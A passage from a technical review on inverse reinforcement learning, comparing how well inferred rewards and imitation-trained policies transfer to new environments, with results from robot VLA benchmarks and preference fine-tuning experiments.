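Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the problem contains a variable the agent cannot affect. Many problems do, with the weather, customer demand and stock prices as common examples. An expert who gets a bonus for sunshine behaves exactly like one who doesn't, in every environment, because neither can change the weather. This does limited harm, since the bonus would matter only to an agent that could control the weather. They therefore give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts is good enough for a particular third environment even though it can't be fully identified.

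### A reward and its exact opposite

All these conditions assume that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that when the policies are estimated, two environments might satisfy the equations in principle but determine the reward poorly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example that shows how severe this problem can be.

There are two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. Under the first law, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Under the second law, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it slightly to 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

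Suppose that an algorithm recovers the negative of the true reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first law the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random, which is also optimal for the negated reward. Under the second law the true reward makes the expert slightly favor action 1 in state 0. The table gives the percentages for β = 0.01.

| Transition law | What the actions do in state 0 | Action 1 in state 0, true reward | Action 1 in state 0, negated reward |
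|---|---|---|---|
| first expert's | nothing | 50% | 50% |
| second expert's | action 0 raises the chance of staying from 25% to 26% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| new | action 0 stays, action 1 moves to state 1 for good | 79% | 4% |

Under the negated reward, the second expert scores only about 0.0001 below the best policy. An observer would need to see about 50,000 visits to state 0 before the expert's preference for action 1 was as large as even one standard error of the count.

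Under the new law the choice in state 0 matters a great deal. An agent with the true reward soon moves to state 1 and collects 1 per step from then on. An agent with the negated reward usually stays where it is. Starting from state 0, its true value is about 5.9, when 15.5 was possible. An agent that starts in state 1 can't leave and loses nothing, so with both starting states equally likely the average loss is about 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula they print for the new law lets the agent leave state 1 and never keeps it in state 0. That version gives a loss of only about 1.1, so the formula is probably a misprint for the law described here, which reproduces their figure.)

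What an observer can learn depends on what the actions change, and they change almost nothing under either expert's law, even though one law usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1. The rewards that shaping can add under a given law form a subspace, and here the two subspaces nearly coincide. The rank condition tests only whether they overlap in anything more than the constants, so its result is the same whether the angle between them is a thousandth of a degree or a right angle.

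Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the tilt. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle between two transition laws is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. They prove that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every transition law, with

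ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ depend on the problem. Picture two strips of fog, each hiding a line on which the true reward might lie. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the strips overlap in a small patch. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long, and the recovered reward can be far from the true one while staying inside both strips. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

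Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested transfer on a windy grid. They recovered a reward from two experts, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind, then used it in a south wind and in a calm grid where the actions' effects were swapped. Transfer improved as stronger wind made the two experts' transition laws more different. Their bound is far too loose to predict how well a reward will transfer. One factor in it grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and for rewards of size 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is nearly 500 million. They acknowledge that the bound's constants tend to be large and describe the worst case.

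Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to transition laws close to the expert's own. The apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate arises because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards, and their bound grows with that limit. Skalse and Abate allow shaping terms of any size, so even a tiny mismatch between environments, multiplied by a large enough potential, can outweigh everything else.

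Real people add a further difficulty because they don't follow these models of slightly random choice. Skalse and Abate study the model in which an expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. They prove that an observer can be wrong about how random the expert is and still rank all policies correctly, but can't be wrong about anything else. In the two-state example, a slight habit of pressing one button more than the other would outweigh a preference of 50.2 percent to 49.8.

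### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Two environments can be uninformative, so it helps to choose them well. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person's own reward, such as one for courtesy in traffic, stays the same, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car.

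An agent can learn a person's rewards quickly if it designs the tasks the person demonstrates. It sets up an environment where every state offers a choice between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0, and it adds a known bonus for staying. The person's choice in each state shows whether that state's hidden reward plus the bonus is above or below zero. Each demonstration therefore halves the uncertainty about every state's reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each one to within 0.01.

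No such guarantee is possible when someone else, possibly an adversary, chooses the tasks. If the same task keeps coming back, the agent never learns the rest of the reward, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues count a mistake each time the agent does worse than the person would have by more than a tolerance ε and receives a correction. For a reward with d unknown parameters, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

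Designing arbitrary tasks is rarely practical. A robotics lab can more easily change the friction or weight of an object and ask a skilled operator for another demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) considers a learner that has a fixed list of transition laws and chooses the one under which the expert acts next. In a warm-up phase, the learner goes through the list in order because it knows too little to choose. In the active phase, it picks the law under which it estimates that the expert's behavior would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

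After the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed laws shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the list's length. For learners that keep cycling, the same analysis gives a guarantee that worsens with every redundant law. There may be an additional error for a law outside the list. More demonstrations will not reduce that error if behavior under the new law depends on a part of the reward that no listed law reveals.

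Villin and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten laws and was then tested on 1,000 unseen laws. In the "evenly varied" lists, all pairs of laws differed substantially. In the "unevenly varied" lists, some laws were similar to one another and others differed from the rest. The table gives the worst loss on the unseen laws, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

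| Method | Demonstrations from | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active IRL without warm-up | laws the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active IRL, two phases | laws the learner chose | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, cycling through the list | all ten laws | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | one law | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning | one law | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, robust imitation | several laws | 4.91 | 24.47 |

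With demonstrations from a single law, behavioral cloning did better than IRL on both kinds of list, the opposite of what the reward-transfer argument predicts. This happened even though the IRL learner had the advantage of optimizing a new policy for its inferred reward under each new law, while the clone used one policy throughout. If the inferred reward is wrong in directions that matter under the new law, optimizing for it can be worse than repeating the old behavior.

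The finding that active selection needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from a second experiment, with 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The proof covers only the version with a warm-up, which caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. When an expert wanders at random through an open maze, the learner can infer that all the places the expert can reach are worth the same.

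The environments were small, the expert was a program that behaved as the model assumed, and evaluating each candidate reward required solving every environment on the list. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with a human operator and a real robot arm.

### Varied demonstrations help both methods

On the evenly varied lists, using several laws instead of one cut IRL's loss from 18.18 to about 3. But RIME, which imitates experts under several laws and infers no reward to re-optimize, reached a loss of 4.91 with a single policy that received no information about the new law. Most of the improvement over behavioral cloning therefore did not require re-optimizing a reward. On the unevenly varied lists, RIME did worse than cloning, and careful selection combined with a reward was clearly best.

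Villin and colleagues did not test a policy that takes the transition law as an input and learns from demonstrations under many laws. They mention such policies only as a way to save computation. That kind of policy would have been the closest equivalent to a large pretrained policy, and to the walker's clone that can see whether the bridge is standing.

The third premise of the reward-transfer argument thus holds only under conditions that also weaken the fifth, that a copied policy does not adapt. Demonstrations from one environment usually leave the reward too uncertain to carry over, unless the observer can assume that it depends only on the state. Demonstrations from many environments can determine the reward, but a policy trained on them can also learn how the right action changes with the circumstances. Inferring the reward may still require fewer environments. Two well-chosen ones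 may determine it completely, while a policy trained on the same two would have to generalize from them to every other transition law.

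## How far policies trained by imitation generalize, and why

Robotics companies now train policies much like the one that Villin and colleagues did not test. These policies receive inputs that show the condition of the environment, and they are trained on recordings from many homes and several kinds of robot. If such a policy works in conditions that nobody demonstrated, then the fifth premise of the reward-transfer argument, that a copied policy does not adapt, is false for that policy.

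### Why varied demonstrations help

Suppose the demonstrations come from several environments, and let c stand for the environment. If the policy's input includes c, the best policy under the cloning objective does in each environment what the expert did there. If the input leaves c out, the best policy is a blend:

π(a | s) = Σ p(c | s) π_E(a | s, c)

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and p(c | s) is the share of the demonstrations at state s that come from environment c. If half the recordings of the walker at the river come from before the flood and half from after, a clone that cannot see the bridge sets off toward it half the time, whether or not the bridge is standing.

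So for a cloned policy to adapt, its demonstrations must vary and its input must show what differed between them. Camera images show most of what differs between two kitchens, and the opening lines of a document usually show whether it is a contract or a recipe. A policy with such inputs can respond to a new environment as it would to any other input.

An experiment in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) shows the blending problem and a way to fix it, although it varied the quality of the demonstrations and not the environment. π0.7 is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data include clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models at work. The researchers labeled episodes with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and put these labels in the policy's prompt. At test time, the prompt specifies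 quality 5 and no mistakes.

To see whether the labels mattered, researchers sorted laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Without labels, adding worse demonstrations could make the policy worse, but with labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average demonstration got worse.

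Training on varied tasks also helped policies generalize. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20 percent of their robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. The first model did much worse on short tasks that neither had been trained on.

When demonstrations vary too little, different policies can fit them equally well, just as different reward functions can. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a real robot arm to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimeters. Then they told it to rotate the banana. Two existing VLAs, π0.5 (a predecessor of π0.7) and OTTER, failed, although both were almost perfect on the practiced pairs. The demonstrations paired each object with only one action, so a policy that responds only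 to the object fits them exactly as well as one that also responds to the verb.

The researchers' own model did transfer the skills. It keeps its vision and language networks frozen and feeds the object's location and the skill's name into the action network separately. It also learned by behavioral cloning, so that method does not inevitably cause the failure seen in the other two models. A designer can resolve the ambiguity through the network's structure, much as Fu and colleagues resolved it for rewards by restricting them to depend only on the state.

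### How mistakes add up

The classic quadratic bound on a clone's mistakes rests on a pessimistic assumption. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar states, and never recovers after its first mistake. If the task has T steps, a first mistake at step t leads to at most T − t + 1 mistakes in all, so the expected total is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

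With an error rate of one in a thousand steps, this comes to about 5 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and about 500 in a task of 1,000 steps. A policy that always recovered would average 0.1 mistakes in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

Foster and colleagues, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), show that the quadratic growth is often avoidable. The classic bound holds ε fixed as tasks get longer. But a policy that uses the same network at every step gets T training examples from each demonstration, so longer tasks also provide more data. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert's policy, and training maximizes log-probability on n demonstrations. Then the expected shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

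R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among.

If a task can only succeed or fail, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the task's length. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T, as it does for learners that consult the expert during practice. The classic bound of T² times the error rate per step still holds, but under these conditions that rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the product grows only linearly. Foster and colleagues also prove that consulting the expert cannot improve on this result without further assumptions about the policies.

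Both results assume that the policy runs under the same transition law as the demonstrations. They extend to several environments if we treat the choice of environment as part of the starting state. A hundred kitchens then form one large decision process, and the bound limits the average loss over all of them. The loss in any one kitchen can be much higher, up to L/p for a kitchen that makes up a fraction p of the mix when the average loss is L. For example, a policy that fails on 1 percent of all runs could fail every time in a kitchen that accounts for 1 percent of them. Neither result gives a guarantee for an environment outside the mix, where success depends on how the network generalizes.

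### Which models only imitate

Base language models, which have had only pretraining, are a clean test of the fifth premise, and so are most VLAs. Developers also trained the most capable public language models on rewards, so when one of these models solves an unfamiliar problem, it is unclear how much of its success comes from imitation. Sun and van der Schaar describe preference fine-tuning as standard for general chat systems, and they credit reinforcement learning with the ability of models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reflect on a problem before answering.

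Rewards can also influence an imitation-trained policy through its data. π0.7's training objective is an approximate log-likelihood and contains no reward, but some of its recordings come from an earlier model that Physical Intelligence trained by reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues describe this as a kind of distillation, in which a general model learns the abilities of specialists. π0.7 matched those specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. A version trained without any recordings of robots running on their own did significantly worse, so part of π0.7's dexterity on these tasks probably comes from the earlier training with a reward. The quality score in π0.7's prompt is also a human judgment of results, but the policy receives it as an input and does not try to maximize it.

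The tests on unfamiliar tasks give clearer evidence about imitation. Ai and colleagues kept recordings of robots attempting those tasks out of the training data, so π0.7 could not have learned them by copying a specialist. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are harder to classify because they build on Gemini, a language model that was also trained with rewards.

### New homes, new tasks and new bodies

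Until recently, even impressive robots worked mainly in the environments where they had trained. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its first vision-language-action model, π0, and other models of the time were evaluated in settings that closely matched their training data. The company presented π0.5 as a model that generalizes to entirely new environments, though "far from perfect".

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill. It followed a high share of the instructions, far more than either of the earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

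π0.7 is more limited on longer unfamiliar tasks. The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps, from grasping the handle to closing the fryer. The researchers then trained a second network on those spoken steps, without any new recordings of robot motion, and it guided π0.7 about as well as the person had. Air fryers were not completely new to the model, because similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues say their data is so broad that it is hard to quantify how novel a test is.

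The results on new robot bodies matter most for the reward-transfer argument, since a different body changes the transition law. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry data on light two-armed robots and none on the paired UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts to fold shirts with the UR5e arms. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6 percent. Operators of the light robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the heavier arms better.

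π0.7 did laundry on the UR5e without anyone re-optimizing a reward, and copying the recorded movements would not have been enough. Its training data covered other tasks on the UR5e and laundry on other robots, so only the combination was new. In the disabled-ant experiment, the copied policy did not move forward at all, but it had only ever controlled one healthy body. The π0.7 result is good evidence that a policy trained by imitation can recombine what its data cover, but it doesn't show what such a policy would do with a body it had never controlled.

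Google DeepMind (2025) reported similar transfer for Gemini Robotics 1.5. Tasks that appeared in training only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on the humanoid Apollo and on a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa. The company released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a single trained network controlled a newer Apollo with two different kinds of hand, as well as a two-armed Franka with a gripper. But Parada (2026) called transferring skills between bodies "incredibly difficult" in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

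Google DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, which Parada (2026) presented in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier model, depending on the type of task. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on the table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping trash into a dustpan.

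On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in the order the line needed, with 96 percent success. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the overall job. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网. These results show that VLAs are becoming useful, but they are weaker evidence of generalization than the shirt-folding test, because a model can also improve on a set of tasks by training on them more.

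### Robot policies under controlled changes

When a robot is tested in a new home, many things change at once, so its success or failure doesn't show which change mattered. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one change at a time. It adds 22 perturbations to LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Ten affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's sense of its own position, three the execution of its commands, and two the objects in the scene. The goal and the test for success stay the same.

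Chen and colleagues tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) already trained for LIBERO, and introduced the perturbations only during testing. Each perturbation had three strengths. With 40 tasks and five runs per task, this made 13,200 perturbed runs per model, plus 200 unperturbed ones. The models' success rates ranged from 79 to 97 percent without perturbations and averaged between 40 and 63 percent with them. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, to a third of the normal rate on average.

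Most of these perturbations alter the policy's inputs. Two come closest to changing the transition law. "Object dynamics" multiplies the objects' mass and friction by random factors, between 0.8 and 1.25 in the mild version and between 0.5 and 2 in the strong one. "Action delay" makes the arm carry out each command one, three or five steps late. On average, the seven models kept about 70 percent of their normal success rate under changed object dynamics and about 48 percent under delay. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

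| Model | No perturbation | Average of all 22 | Mass and friction, mild | Mass and friction, strong | Delay of 1 step | Delay of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 15.5 |

The losses under mild perturbations look suspicious. π0.5 lost at least 21 points under the mildest version of every perturbation, including image compression so light that a person would hardly notice it. It succeeded 75.5 percent of the time with one irrelevant object on the table, and 93 percent with five. Chen and colleagues list chance, peculiarities of particular tasks and lucky side effects as possible reasons for such reversals, but with 200 runs per setting, a rise of 17.5 points is unlikely to be chance.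 Part of the loss may come from something the perturbed runs have in common besides the perturbations. If so, the averages understate how robust these policies are, and the change in success from mild to strong perturbations is a better guide.

By that measure, changes in mass and friction hardly matter, probably because the right actions barely change. A bowl that weighs twice as much still goes where the gripper carries it, so the demonstrated motion still works. Such changes therefore test the fifth premise only weakly.

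Delay is a better test, and here every model got steadily worse. When commands arrive late, a good policy has to allow for the ones still on their way, but a VLA's input does not normally include those commands or the length of the delay. These policies had not been trained with delays either, so their failure is what the premise predicts. But policies can be trained with delays. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds when they trained π0.7, to keep the robot moving smoothly while the network computes its next actions. Chen and colleagues did not test π0.7, so their results do not show how much this would help.

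Adding random errors to the robot's commands tests more directly whether mistakes compound, but the results conflict. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested π0 and other VLAs under 17 perturbations and found that noise in the actions did the most damage. With noise of 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the permitted range, π0 succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, and with noise of 0.1 it failed every time. They attribute this to errors that accumulate quadratically once the robot leaves familiar states. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, however, π0.5 succeeded 73 percent of the time with noise of 0.01 and 68.5 percent with noise of nominally the same 0.1. The models differ, and the kinds of noise may too, so neither result establishes how fast errors grow in VLAs generally.

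Guo and colleagues then trained the policy with the action noise that would hurt it most, and trained it to give the same actions when irrelevant features of its input changed. This raised π₀'s average success across the 17 perturbations by 12.6 points, using recorded demonstrations and no reward. An earlier method that only cleans up the camera images had produced no measurable gain on non-visual perturbations. Both results fit the coverage explanation, that a clone becomes robust to the kinds of variation it trains on.

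### Moved cameras and new starting poses

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had found even larger losses across ten models and seven kinds of perturbation. Moving the camera and starting the arm in a different pose lowered success rates the most. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Original | New background | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
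| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that these models rely on memorized positions and fixed links between images and actions. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target object was somewhere new. Some also ignored their instructions. The researchers credit diverse training with making π₀ and a variant of it more robust, but their figures support this only in part, because π₀ had the second-lowest success rate of all ten models from a new starting pose.

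Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, offer a different diagnosis for the moved camera. They distinguish the part of a VLA that turns images into a description of where things are from the part that decides what to do about it, and suspect that only the former fails. To test this, they froze all of π0.5 and inserted a single adjustment to the visual features F:

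F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

The vectors γ and β scale and shift each feature by an amount that is the same for every image. Together they contain about 4,000 numbers, which Li and colleagues fitted using one human demonstration per task from the new viewpoint. Average success under new viewpoints rose from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. A larger adjustment inside the vision network, with 4.7 million numbers, reached 90.8 percent.

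This is strong evidence for their diagnosis. Rescaling the visual features in the same way for every image could not have taught the network how to pick up a bowl, so the frozen part must already have been able to do it. Fei and colleagues are right that the policies break, but when the camera moves, the problem is mostly in vision and easy to repair. The same explanation does not obviously cover new starting poses, where the camera stays in place but the arm begins in a position from which no demonstration started. That looks more like a gap in what the demonstrations covered, and Li and colleagues did not test it.

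A policy's failure after the camera moves is also weak evidence about whether rewards transfer better than policies, since a reward network that uses the same images has the same problem. Re-optimizing such a reward could even worsen the agent's behavior, because the agent would seek out whatever the network now scored too highly. Moving the camera would affect neither a reward computed from the objects' true positions nor a policy that received those positions.

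Neither LIBERO-MOR nor LIBERO-Plus tests an agent that infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimizes a new policy for it under the changed conditions. RIPT-VLA, one of the models in LIBERO-Plus, had extra reinforcement learning before the test, but without the perturbations, and moving the camera reduced its performance about as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. The benchmarks therefore measure how much performance drops for policies trained by imitation, but they don't show whether an inferred reward would have done better.

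Delaying the arm would be the most informative condition for such a comparison, because it changes the right actions but a reward for finishing the task would still apply. The re-optimizing agent would need to practice with the delayed arm, so to be fair, the clone should get a few new demonstrations under the same delay. One new demonstration per task was enough when the camera was moved.

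## What training on a reward adds to an imitated policy

After imitation, developers of chat and reasoning models usually train the model on a reward, which costs more and is harder to keep stable. Most of the evidence suggests they do this because a reward can be easier to learn from limited data than the policy that maximizes it, and because training on a reward lets a model practice on its own outputs. Their practice therefore does little to support the argument that rewards transfer to new conditions better than policies do.

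### A detour that should lose information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why two-stage preference fine-tuning has usually outperformed direct training when researchers compared them. The two-stage method, which is the usual one, trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy against that reward model. Direct methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The two-stage method's advantage is puzzling because training a reward model first can only lose information about what people prefer. The responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning add none, because the reward model scores them and no person does.

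Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. Suppose that an entropy bonus with weight 1 replaces the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best policy for a reward r then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so for two responses to the same prompt

log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference. Finding the reward that best explains the comparisons is therefore the same problem as finding the policy that best explains them, if the reward and policy networks can represent the same functions and training finds the optimum.

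Real training behaved differently. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and were trained on the same comparisons, and the reward model only added a layer to output the score. In the offline version, DPO trained the policy on the original comparisons. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. Everything else, including the number of training steps, was the same.

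With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgments.

### Explanations that fall short

Labeling a policy's own samples adds no information beyond the old comparisons, because the labels come from a reward model trained on those comparisons. In principle, one could compute the best policy from that reward model without sampling at all. DPO may fail to keep the policy close to the reference model on responses that the data don't cover. That probably contributes to the advantage of training on a reward in general, but in this experiment both versions had the same penalty for drifting from the reference model.

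Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training to test whether redundant samples make the search easier even though they add no information. The win rate barely changed. To test whether reward models just make better use of varied data, they built a narrow dataset in which a single policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online training still improved on the offline policy.

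The separate reward model ranked summaries better than scores computed from a policy's probabilities, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of summaries. But the reward model and the policy started from the same network and used the same data, so this difference also needs an explanation.

### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is a simpler function than the policy. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than completing one, and computer scientists believe many problems have this gap between verification and generation. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model can learn the reward accurately from too little data to train an accurate policy directly. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches through all policies.

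To learn the reward in a maze, for example, a network needs comparisons in which a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is ranked above another path, whereas to learn the policy it needs the best direction in every cell.

In the summarization task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The researchers then looked for tasks where online training should lose its advantage. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which is hardly more complex than judging them, and online training gained about one point at most. In another, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order. Judging by this metric requires knowing the reference,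 which is also enough to write a good summary by copying it. Online training gained nothing there, although there was still room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

The hypothesis predicted where the advantage would vanish, so these two results are stronger evidence for it than another result favoring the online method would have been. Still, all the experiments involve summarization, and two-word summaries also give the reward model less variety to select from.

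Swamy and colleagues equate their explanation with Ng and Russell's classical case for IRL, but it matches only one part of that case, the claim that a reward is more succinct. In the experiments, only the particular posts change between training and test. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage disappears with enough data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. An advantage that came from transfer would survive any amount of data from the old environment. For example, the walker's clone at the river would not learn the detour from any number of recordings made before the flood.

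A similar result holds for demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions for which any one of many correct answers is enough. Suppose each question has ten correct answers. A demonstrator who is always right might use any one or more of the ten, choosing evenly among them, which allows 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different policies for one question and about 10³⁰¹ for a hundred questions. All of these policies maximize the same reward, which marks the ten answers to each question as correct.

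Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training, which tries to match how the demonstrator chooses, can fail when only the set of possible rewards is small. They give another algorithm that falls short of a perfect demonstrator by at most the order of

log|𝓡| / m

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards and m the number of demonstrations. The corresponding bound for cloning contains the number of candidate policies, which can be vastly larger. The guarantee covers new questions from the same source as the training questions, so here too the reward saves data and does not extend the policy to new conditions.

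### What developers want from a reward model

Besides the ease of collecting comparisons, Sun and van der Schaar give two reasons for training an explicit reward model (a network with a separate output for the score). First, in mathematics, fine-tuning on worked solutions often improves accuracy on familiar types of question but doesn't produce reasoning that generalizes, while a model that optimizes a reward can discover such reasoning by itself. Second, a reward model can filter out weak responses while the system is in use, which neither prompting nor fine-tuning can do.

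Easier data collection saves money, and filtering uses the reward without computing a new policy from it. Of these reasons, only the one about mathematics concerns generalization. In mathematics, the reward can be a rule that checks the final answer, as in DeepSeek-R1, so developers don't have to infer it from behavior.

### Inferring a reward from the same demonstrations

Preference fine-tuning gives the model preference comparisons that it did not have during imitation, so an improvement may come from the extra data alone. IRL from demonstrations can be compared more closely with imitation because both can use the same examples.

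Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a form of IRL that differs from cloning by a single term. It minimizes the average, over the tokens in the demonstrations, of

−log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ v(s′))²

The part before the plus sign is the cloning objective, and setting λ to zero leaves only that part. The expression in parentheses is, up to scale, the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula assigns to a policy π with state values v. The extra term therefore keeps the implied reward small, similar to Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards.

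This method produced slightly better and more varied text than cloning on summarization, arithmetic word problems and translation, without training on the model's own samples. Adding those samples made a small model's answers to the word problems more varied but hardly changed its accuracy. In single-turn text generation, a model can't take back a token, so it learns less from practice about recovering from mistakes than a robot would.

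Wulfmeier and colleagues also measured how well the inferred rewards ranked the model's outputs, using a version of the method that included some of the model's own samples. The rewards' rank correlation with standard quality metrics was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and only 0.17 for the word problems. A cloned model's own scores had correlations near zero. The inferred reward contained some information about quality, but not much for the word problems, where only the final number counts.

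Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: its length, its mix of five topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. It has 44 weights and a constant, which PARED refits as the policy changes.

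Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's responses with the untrained model's on 800 new prompts. The table gives the trained model's win percentage, leaving out ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
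|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| Inferred reward alone | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Imitation, then inferred reward | 85.8 | 65.5 |
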